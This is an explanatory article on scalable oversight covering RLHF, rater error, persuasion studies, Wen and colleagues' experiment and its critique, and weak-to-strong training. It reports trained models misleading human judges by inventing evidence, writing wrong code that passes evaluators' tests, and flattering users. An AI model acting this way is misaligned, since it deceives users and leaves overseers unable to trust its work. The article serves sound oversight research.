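# Overseeing stronger AI when the supervisor cannot tell plausible answers from correct ones

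## What goes wrong when a supervisor cannot tell a plausible answer from a correct one?

Scalable oversight is the part of AI alignment research that looks for ways for people, or weaker AI systems, to accurately judge the work of a stronger AI system. It is needed because of how developers train language models. After its first training on large amounts of text, a model only continues the text it is given. To turn it into an assistant, developers have judges compare its answers, then train it to give more answers like the ones the judges preferred. This works well when the judges can tell good answers from bad ones. When they cannot, they may approve both correct answers and answers that only seem correct, and training leads the model to give more of both.

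The supervisor is the person or model whose judgments steer the training. The process goes wrong when some wrong answers look better than some right ones and training keeps selecting the answers that look better. This can happen even if the supervisor is careful and the AI doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

### From approval to reward

Reinforcement learning makes a system more likely to repeat actions that received a high numerical reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but there is no such score for a good summary or good advice. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) described a substitute, first used for simulated robots and Atari games. A person compares two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and the system infers a reward function that fits these choices.

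Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. The model then produced several answers to each prompt, and the contractors ranked them. A second network, the reward model, learned from these rankings to predict which answer a contractor would prefer, giving each answer a single score. Next, the language model answered prompts from a new set of about 31,000 that had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to produce answers with higher scores. Developers can repeat the process by collecting rankings of the improved model's answers.

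This loop is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or RLAIF when another AI model gives the verdicts. Training uses a reward model because it needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so no human reads most of the answers that training rewards. Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the answer chosen in a comparison is often just the best of those shown, and that all of them may be wrong.

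### Correctness, approval and the proxy

Every answer in the loop has a true quality, a human verdict and a score from the reward model, and these can come apart. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, write them as R*, R^human and R^train. Their programming experiment makes each one concrete:

- R* is 1 if a program passes every unit test for its problem, about 34 on average. (A unit test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the right one.)
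- R^human is the verdict of a student who has ten minutes to decide whether the program works.
- R^train is 1 if the program passes the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because their evaluators, left to themselves, wrote only two or three easy tests per program.

The students' verdicts correlated more strongly with the two-test rule (0.59) than with actual correctness (0.49). The rule is therefore a decent model of the students' approval, but it also misses the errors they miss.

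Researchers have studied the gap between the proxy and human approval at length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trains a proxy on its preferences. Outputs are then optimized for the proxy's score, either through reinforcement learning or through best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one that scores highest. As this optimization gets stronger, the gold score first rises and then falls. People can often spot the resulting failures. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters. Raters reject such output, and the next round of ratings corrects the proxy.

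Fresh ratings cannot close the gap between approval and correctness when they come from the same person the output fooled, because they train the same mistake into the reward model again. A system that wins approval through the judge's errors is judge hacking, and each wrong answer the judge approves is a false positive.

### Noise averages out and shared error does not

Suppose five people rate an answer independently, and each is wrong 30% of the time. Their majority is wrong only when at least three of them err together:

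10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163

So the panel errs about 16% of the time, and a larger panel would err less. But suppose a polished wrong answer fools each of the same five raters with probability 70%. Swapping 0.3 and 0.7 in the sum shows that the majority would approve the answer about 84% of the time, and adding raters would make this worse. The five still reach their verdicts separately, but the answer biases them all in the same direction, and a majority vote amplifies whichever verdict the typical rater favors.

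Training on many labels pools verdicts in much the same way. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, remark in passing that a model which learns directly from human judgements cannot improve on them "except by removing unsystematic errors". Statistical accounts of RLHF usually describe it as inferring a hidden reward from noisy and varied preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review with the same title as Lambert's book, also describes it this way. If noise were the only problem, more data would help a great deal.

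*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that the improvement training can achieve grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the model may drift from its starting point. Random errors in the labels change only the constant factor. But the paper defines the true reward as human preference itself, so an error that all the raters share would count as part of the truth. The theorem therefore gives no assurance against polished wrong answers that fool all the raters.

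A weak supervisor's mistakes are rarely uniform noise. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes them as dependent on the example, which makes them much harder to correct because the supervisor is repeatedly wrong on the hard cases.

### A worked example

Suppose that half of a model's answers to a hard question are correct, 40% are wrong and plain, and 10% are wrong and polished. A judge approves 60% of the correct answers (some are hard to follow), 30% of the plain wrong ones and 80% of the polished wrong ones. Each round of training multiplies each kind's share by its approval rate, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. In the first round, the products are 0.30, 0.12 and 0.08, which sum to 0.50. After rescaling, 60% of answers are correct, 24% are wrong and plain, and 16% are wrong and polished.

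| Round | Correct | Wrong and plain | Wrong and polished | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 24.0% | 16.0% | 56.0% |
| 2 | 64.3% | 12.9% | 22.9% | 60.7% |
| 3 | 63.5% | 6.4% | 30.1% | 64.1% |
| 4 | 59.4% | 3.0% | 37.6% | 66.6% |

Accuracy rises for two rounds and then falls, while approval rises throughout. Accuracy improves at first because training removes obvious mistakes, which the judge can recognize. The share of correct answers grows only while their approval rate, 60%, is above the average for all answers. Once the average passes 60%, polished wrong answers start to replace correct ones. They outnumber correct answers by the sixth round. By the tenth, accuracy is 22% and approval is 76%, so a developer who tracks only approval would think the model had improved steadily.

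For comparison, suppose the judge approves 30% of all wrong answers, whether or not they are polished. This judge is still poor and rejects 40% of correct answers, but accuracy rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and then 94%. The damage in the table therefore comes entirely from polished wrong answers that look better than correct ones.

The example resembles real training, although real training adjusts a network's parameters rather than a table of shares. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Lambert derives the optimal model under this penalty, which gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If the reward is the logarithm of the approval rate, one round of the example corresponds to β = 1 and four rounds to β = ¼, so weakening the penalty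 is equivalent to running more rounds. The right penalty would stop the model at round two, but finding that round requires knowing the true accuracies, and a supervisor who knew them would not need the penalty.

The example assumes that the judge and the set of possible answers stay fixed. In practice, judges might get better at spotting polished wrong answers, while models might find more convincing ones. Experiments are needed to tell which effect is stronger, and Wen and colleagues found that evaluators approved more wrong answers after RLHF.

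### Tasks with an outside check, and tasks without one

For some tasks, developers can replace the judge's impressions with automatic checks that ignore style. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, and unit tests check whether a program behaves as specified. Training on such signals is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These checks cover only what someone wrote into them, though. A program can pass the two simplest tests and fail the other 32, and a proof checker cannot verify that the formal statement expresses the theorem its author intended.

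Policy advice has no checker of any kind. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on oversight methods, uses it to illustrate the problem, because a supervisor who does not understand the science in a long report, or what its recommendations would lead to, cannot give feedback that makes the report more correct.

Research judgement poses a similar problem, which matters because AI developers hope to hand much of AI safety research to AI agents. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could produce a convincing but badly mistaken case that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent attempts sabotage. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy ones. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus, but in others human judgement is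 systematically wrong. One of the paper's examples is deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about the next model.

By much the same argument as in the table above, agents that learn from reviewers' approval stop making the errors reviewers catch, so the remaining errors are mostly ones reviewers miss. The agents' mistakes may also differ from human ones, which makes reviewers' experience with their colleagues' mistakes less useful. Someone then has to combine the findings. Ten papers that each suggest a model is safe make a strong case if they are independent, but if they all rest on the same unproven assumption, they can all be wrong together. They may not be independent, because the agents that wrote them share weights and training data and the people who reviewed them share biases.

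Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that an ether carried light, and abandoned the idea only after experiments and a better theory showed they were wrong. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that safety research can count on this kind of correction, because an overly optimistic assessment might lead people to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues base this on argument rather than measurement, and they grant that people still catch many of today's errors fairly easily. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful about part of the field, because much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. There is some evidence for this where success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise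 training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and caving in to a user's opinion, and used benchmark scores to decide what worked. The agents' best methods beat experienced researchers' ideas on all seven faults for which the researchers proposed any, although the researchers had no chance to revise theirs. The paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cautions that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with that kind of research, which includes deciding whether a benchmark measures the right thing.

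### The proposed remedies and how researchers test them

One can hope that a strong model will learn more than its supervisor knows, or try to make the supervisor a better judge.

In **weak-to-strong training**, a strong model (the student) trains on labels from a weaker one. The hope is that the student can already do the task and needs the labels only to identify which task is wanted. If the student becomes more accurate than the labels, the result is called weak-to-strong generalization. Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered, (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak), where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the performance gap recovered is one half.

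*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed **recursive reward modelling**, which trains AI assistants on easier tasks so that they can help people evaluate a harder one, and then repeats the step. To judge a novel written by an AI, for instance, a person might use assistants that summarise the plot and check how the characters develop. People can train those assistants without AI help because a summary is easier to assess than a novel.

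In **debate**, a zero-sum game, two AIs are given a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements to a judge, who picks a winner. Irving and colleagues base their hopes for debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In a proposer-critic version, one AI answers and the other assesses the answer.

Researchers usually compare debate with a baseline called **consultancy**, in which a single AI argues to the judge for an answer the experimenters assign, and nobody argues back. In many experiments, the assigned answer is wrong half the time. In **open consultancy**, the AI argues for whichever answer it prefers, so how often it defends a wrong one depends on its accuracy.

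To test an oversight method, an experimenter has to know the right answers while the judge does not. In **sandwiching**, non-experts use the method to supervise a model on questions that experts can answer. The experimenter then compares the answers the non-experts reach with those of the experts.

Experts are expensive, so many experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Several people with no time limit determined the correct answers. Experimenters typically hide the passage from the judge but let the debaters or the consultant read it and quote from it. This is called information asymmetry. The judge could understand the passage but hasn't read it, which is easy to control in an experiment but only roughly resembles a layperson's position when facing a physicist.

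## Why do people accept convincing wrong answers, and does training on approval make it worse?

The table of training rounds above used an invented judge who approved 80% of polished wrong answers and only 60% of correct ones. Psychologists have studied for decades why real people might judge answers this way, and experiments with AI text have now measured how often they do. There is less evidence on whether training a model on people's approval makes it produce more answers that fool them, and researchers disagree about the main experiment.

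### Ease of reading as a cue to truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information, and it can come from features unrelated to whether a statement is true. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Reber and Schwarz showed people true and false statements in either easy-to-read black on white or hard-to-read yellow on white. People judged the yellow statements true as often as they would have by guessing, but they judged the black ones true more often, whether or not those statements were true.

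People also find a statement more believable when they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is again fluency, since repetition makes a statement easier to process. According to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (2021), people take this ease as a sign of truth because they have learned from experience that the two tend to go together.

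People rely on more than fluency when they judge whether a claim is true. Brashier and Marsh, in *Judging Truth*, say that people start with a bias toward accepting what they hear, because most claims they meet are true. People also treat feelings such as ease as evidence, and they can compare a claim with what they remember, though they don't always do so. A judge who knows little about a subject has few facts to check a claim against, so the initial bias and the feeling of ease presumably have more influence.

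Going by fluency is often sensible. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, use Bayes' theorem to argue that it can be a reliable cue. In terms of odds, the theorem gives

odds(true, given fluent) = odds(true) × P(fluent | true) / P(fluent | false)

Suppose that 80% of the statements a person meets are true, and that 70% of the true ones and 35% of the false ones are fluent, meaning easy to process. Because true statements are twice as likely to be fluent, fluency doubles the odds that a statement is true from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, or about 89%. But a language model can write its right and wrong answers equally fluently, and then fluency is no evidence that an answer is right. If training selects wrong answers that read especially well, wrong answers could be fluent more often than right ones, and a fluent answer would be less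 likely to be right than a clumsy one.

People might learn to rely less on fluency when judging truth, but only if they find out which of their verdicts were wrong. Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless (2014), in *When Fluency Signals Truth*, found that the influence of fluency on truth judgements depends on whether relying on it has worked before. On questions nobody checks, raters never learn that it has stopped working. *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021) adds that people may discount fluency when its cause is obvious, such as a statement they remember having just read. The fluency of a chatbot's clear explanation has no such obvious cause.

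### Which features raise approval of AI text

Reber and Schwarz's statements are short, but an AI's answer may run to a page. Reviewing earlier studies of AI text, Wen and colleagues list several features that lead people to approve flawed answers: an assertive tone, length, and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user). In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) cite older findings that people prefer longer and more detailed explanations. They suggest that chatbots rarely give a bare answer because developers train them on ratings by people with this preference.

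People can approve of an assistant that agrees with them even when the agreement does them no good. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In their experiments with 2,405 participants, those who received validating advice became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, yet they rated the validating assistants higher and trusted them more. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to favor validation.

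In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, including wrong answers, whose explanations should have flaws that a careful reader could catch. The 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was correct, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. Sources made people rely more on correct answers and less on incorrect ones. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people relied on those answers even less than on wrong answers with no explanation. Three explanations are few, but they suggest that readers do catch errors that are easy to see.

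### What a wrong explanation costs

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured the harm from trusting explanations. They gave each of 80 crowdworkers 20 claims to check, half of them true, from a collection whose writers had tried to fool fact-checkers. Some workers saw only the claim. Others also read the ten most relevant Wikipedia passages, as a stand-in for search engine results, or an explanation that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote from those passages, or both. The rest read two ChatGPT explanations side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

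At first the single explanation looks like a success. It raised accuracy from 59% with no help to 74%, about the same as the 73% that people reached with the Wikipedia passages, and it cut the time per claim from 2.53 minutes to 1.01. But ChatGPT's verdict was right on only 78% of the claims, and workers' accuracy depended heavily on which claims those were:

| What workers read | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
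|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People shown a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help, and worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Someone who accepted all of ChatGPT's verdicts would have scored 78%, so the readers' scrutiny seems to have added nothing overall.

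Showing readers both sides raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT had got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the rest. Readers had to choose between two arguments, and ChatGPT could argue well for a false claim. In one case, its supporting explanation stated as fact that the baseball manager Joe Torre was third in career wins. He was fifth, but some readers believed the explanation. Neither kind of explanation made readers significantly more accurate than the Wikipedia passages did.

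If ChatGPT is right on a share p of claims, the figures in the table imply that people's average accuracy is 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) with one explanation and 0.73p + 0.56(1 − p) with explanations for both sides. The two are equal at p = 0.6. Above that, people get more verdicts right from a single explanation, provided these rates hold. A developer who trains on the verdicts should worry more about the column for wrong explanations, because training will reinforce whatever wrong answers the judges accept.

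Si and colleagues also asked people why they had rejected wrong explanations. In about 41% of cases, the explanation had contradicted itself, for example by calling a claim false and then listing facts that supported it. This matches what Kim and colleagues found, and it is uncomfortable because a better writer would not make that mistake.

That study had only 16 people in each group and used a model that is now very old. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) ran a similar test with a newer model and harder questions. High school graduates, 25 in each of five conditions, judged the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They had studied the subjects but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct verdict.

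Participants accepted 54.2% of wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 58.0% when they also saw an explanation arguing for it, and 46.9% when they saw arguments for and against it. The one-sided explanation also raised acceptance of correct answers, from 60.4% to 74.0%, so it carried some information, although the paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative. False trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest with the answer alone (47.3%), lower with the one-sided explanation (43.9%), and lowest with arguments on both sides (40.9%). Each condition had only about 100 verdicts on wrong answers, so the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about seven points. The advantage of showing both sides is therefore suggestive and agrees with Si and colleagues' result, but this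 study alone can't establish it.

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When people found the model's written-out reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and their verdicts were right 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6%, and their verdicts were right 66.7% of the time. Feeling helped was thus a better predictor of accepting an answer than of judging it correctly.

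### The number of claims

Detail may persuade people partly because there is so much of it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total, in which AI systems and people tried to persuade strangers by text. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a persuader. The AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for cash prizes.

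The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but left them 4.1 points behind. The gap closed when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, with messages of about 50 words that arrived after about 90 seconds. Without these limits, it had averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12.

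Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and found that the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they shifted people's views, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Participants could hardly tell when claims were inaccurate, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of just 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Forceful language didn't explain the AI's advantage over the human persuaders, since the AI used fewer intensifying words.

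The link between claims and persuasion is a correlation across group averages. The restricted AI was also both slower and briefer, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the number of claims from the effects of speed and length. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why more claims persuade. Each claim might add a little, one might happen to suit the listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Policy positions also have no answer key, so these experiments measured changes of opinion rather than false positives.

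Still, the results suggest a practical problem for judges. Someone with a few minutes can check only a few of the claims in an answer that makes 37. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This is somewhat reassuring about public opinion but much less so about training, because raters give their verdicts right after reading.

### What happened when models trained on approval

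The studies so far tested AI systems as they were, while Wen and colleagues measured how people's verdicts changed after RLHF. Earlier studies of misleading models had mostly produced the behavior on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive. Wen and colleagues wanted to see whether ordinary training would produce it without anyone intending it.

For the reading task, they used a small, 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The model had to choose between two possible answers to a QuALITY question and argue for its choice. They trained one version with a task-specific reward model, built from people's verdicts on answers and arguments in an earlier debate experiment. They trained another with a general reward model, built from preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two chatbots. For the programming task, they trained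 a 7-billion-parameter coding model on problems from the APPS collection, using the two-test rule as the reward.

They then hired people to judge the models' answers before and after training. On QuALITY, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. On APPS, 10 students experienced in Python judged the programs, and could write tests and run the code. Evaluators didn't know which model had produced an answer, never saw the same question twice and earned more for correct verdicts.

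| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS, two-test rule | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares wrong answers to the same questions. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

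Carelessness doesn't explain the change. Evaluators used the full three minutes on QuALITY before and after the model was trained, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests. The change also wasn't limited to a few gullible people, because error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of the evaluators in the three cases.

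### How the trained models fooled people

Wen and colleagues used the reasons evaluators gave for their verdicts to work out what training had changed. On QuALITY, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but inventions that had sometimes been nonsense or irrelevant to the answer were now to the point. In one case, the trained model made up statistics about the economics of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained model also got better at finding genuine passages that seemed to support a wrong answer.

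The trained model's arguments also became more consistent. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which alerted readers to the error. The trained model defended one answer throughout, and its reasoning errors were subtler. Self-contradiction was the flaw that had most often kept readers from being misled in Si and colleagues' experiment, and here training on approval largely removed it without correcting the answers.

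In programming, the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Many of the trained model's wrong programs passed all of the evaluator's tests, usually three to five, even though evaluators wrote them after training had ended. The trained model made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Its programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled branching, so evaluators stopped trying to follow the logic and relied on their tests. For one problem, the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's program only 26.8%. The evaluator spotted the mistake in the original model's program, which was neatly laid out, but the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried.

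Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded the models for true correctness. Correctness rose, and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the original rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The control is harder to interpret on QuALITY, because the reward there depended only on the chosen answer and nothing encouraged the model to argue well. Evaluators found its explanations unconvincing and often said they were unsure. On APPS, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

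A probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity, can almost perfectly detect faulty programs from a model that researchers have deliberately trained to sabotage code. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own trained model, and it did little better than chance.

### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025). On QuALITY, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so they had no way to check which answer was correct and could only reward arguments that sounded right. The code also cut off the story given to the model in training after about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage. GPT-4o rated 86% to 88% of the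 shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. Under these conditions, training could make the model's arguments more convincing but couldn't make its answers more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then corrected the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and reward rose with it. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

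Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate, because real raters don't have time to check a long article either. That fairly describes many raters, but the paper doesn't mention these limits and presents its pipeline as standard. The human judges in the earlier debate experiment also lacked the full story, but they had help that these reward models did not, including a tool that checked quotations.

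This criticism considerably weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect by default. The finding that evaluators approved many more wrong answers after training still stands. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing the remaining 28% of wrong answers were in their corrected run. Wrong answers can become harder to reject even while a model gets more accurate overall, as happened in the first two rounds of the invented example.

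Neither Wen and colleagues nor Chandna and colleagues tested a model that knows the answer against a judge who doesn't. Wen and colleagues kept the full story from both the reward model and the model in training, while Chandna and colleagues gave it to both or to neither. Experiments that train models against AI judges come closer to testing this case.

The programming result has held up better. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the model could write no more than 384 tokens, which may have pushed it toward dense, unreadable code. Nobody has rerun this task with longer limits. But the reward came from running the program on real tests, so a model could always earn it by solving the problem.

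Other features of the experiment limit how far it generalizes. A 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour to read, and the evaluators had three minutes. People can answer these questions given unlimited time, so the false positives are partly due to haste. But commercial raters may also be hasty, and Wen and colleagues point out that users of sites like Chatbot Arena may spend only a minute on a comparison. In the programming task, the two-test rule stood in for a reward model. A reward model trained on thousands of real verdicts might be harder to exploit, or it might have different weaknesses. Both models were very small by 2026 standards. A stronger model could solve more of the problems correctly, and it could also write more convincing arguments for wrong answers.

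### Evidence from other models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the human study, either with the corrected code or on a current model. The other evidence is less direct. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF and found that more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating afterwards, a 48% increase. On one of its tests, four kinds of misleading language became much more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). On a test of political neutrality, the increases were smaller, between about 4% and 10%. The figures for misleading language don't show whether anyone believed it.

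The evidence on sycophancy is stronger, and some of it comes from products in use. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues analyzed Anthropic's preference data and found that human raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Optimizing for the predicted preferences sometimes made answers more agreeable and less truthful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which such a bias in the data biases the reward and then changes the model's behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems have learned to mislead people in this way. They attribute it to training on feedback from users, who may simply enjoy agreement, and distinguish this from feedback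 by paid annotators.

At least one recent result gives reason to doubt that every round of preference training makes a model more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) first trained a misaligned language model to imitate persuasive text, which increased its effect on people's attitudes by about 0.3 standard deviations. Further training on preferences between answers had no measurable additional effect. The study was not preregistered, and it measured changes in attitude, not whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones.

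## Can a strong model learn the truth from a supervisor who makes plausible mistakes?

Even if raters approve some wrong answers, a model trained on their labels might not learn their mistakes. A model that can write complicated code has presumably also learned something about whether code does what a user asked, so flawed labels might be enough to get it to apply that knowledge. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea using a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of a superhuman AI.

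### Three training runs

For each task, a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, trains on correct labels for half of the data and then labels the other half. A larger model, the strong student, trains only on the supervisor's labels. Another copy of the larger model trains on correct labels, and its performance is the strong ceiling.

The performance gap recovered turns the three accuracies into one number. In one of the team's side experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old image classifier, which labelled 56.6% of pictures correctly. A student trained on AlexNet's labels reached 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels reached 74.9%. So the gap recovered is

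(64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 41.5%

A student that does no better than its supervisor scores 0%, and one that matches the ceiling scores 100%. The score doesn't show which errors remain. Two students can have the same score even if one makes scattered mistakes and the other approves the same wrong answers that fooled its supervisor.

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. For the language tasks, the team turned 22 standard datasets, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, into yes-or-no questions. In the chess task, the model looked for the best move in a puzzle. In the reward modelling task, which used data from the training of ChatGPT, it predicted which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred.

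| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the hardest case from about 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
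| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies, which added 10 to 20 points |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, even though they were trained only to imitate them. But the results differed a lot between tasks, with larger students recovering more of the gap on language tasks and less in chess. Some chess students even did worse than the same model with no puzzle training, so labels from a much weaker supervisor can reduce a model's performance.

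Bootstrapping, in which each model labels data for a slightly larger one, helped on chess puzzles. It helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. Alignment researchers like the idea because people might align a slightly superhuman model and then use it to align the next.

The reward modelling result is the most worrying of the three for RLHF, where a reward model stands in for the human judge. It may also be too optimistic. The "correct" labels in that task were people's preferences, so a student that reached the ceiling would still have learned any errors the raters shared. Burns and colleagues also did not train a chatbot against their reward models. A reward model can be accurate on a fixed set of replies and still have weaknesses that training against it would expose.

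### How the confidence loss works

A student that agreed with its supervisor on every question would have the same accuracy as the supervisor. Plain training on the supervisor's answers pushes the student toward such agreement, and Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data it should end in perfect imitation. In their experiments, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because it learned the task before it learned the supervisor's mistakes.

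The confidence loss counters this by letting the student hold on to its own opinions. A loss is the quantity that training tries to make small, and here it has two parts:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability that the answer is yes, w is the supervisor's, and f̂ is f rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The formula amounts to training the student toward the weighted average (1 − α)w + αf̂.

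Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%. Plain training pulls the student toward 30%. With α = 0.75, the value used for the largest students, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student's estimate barely changes. α starts at zero and grows over the first fifth of training, which gives the student some time to learn the task from the labels before its own predictions dominate the target.

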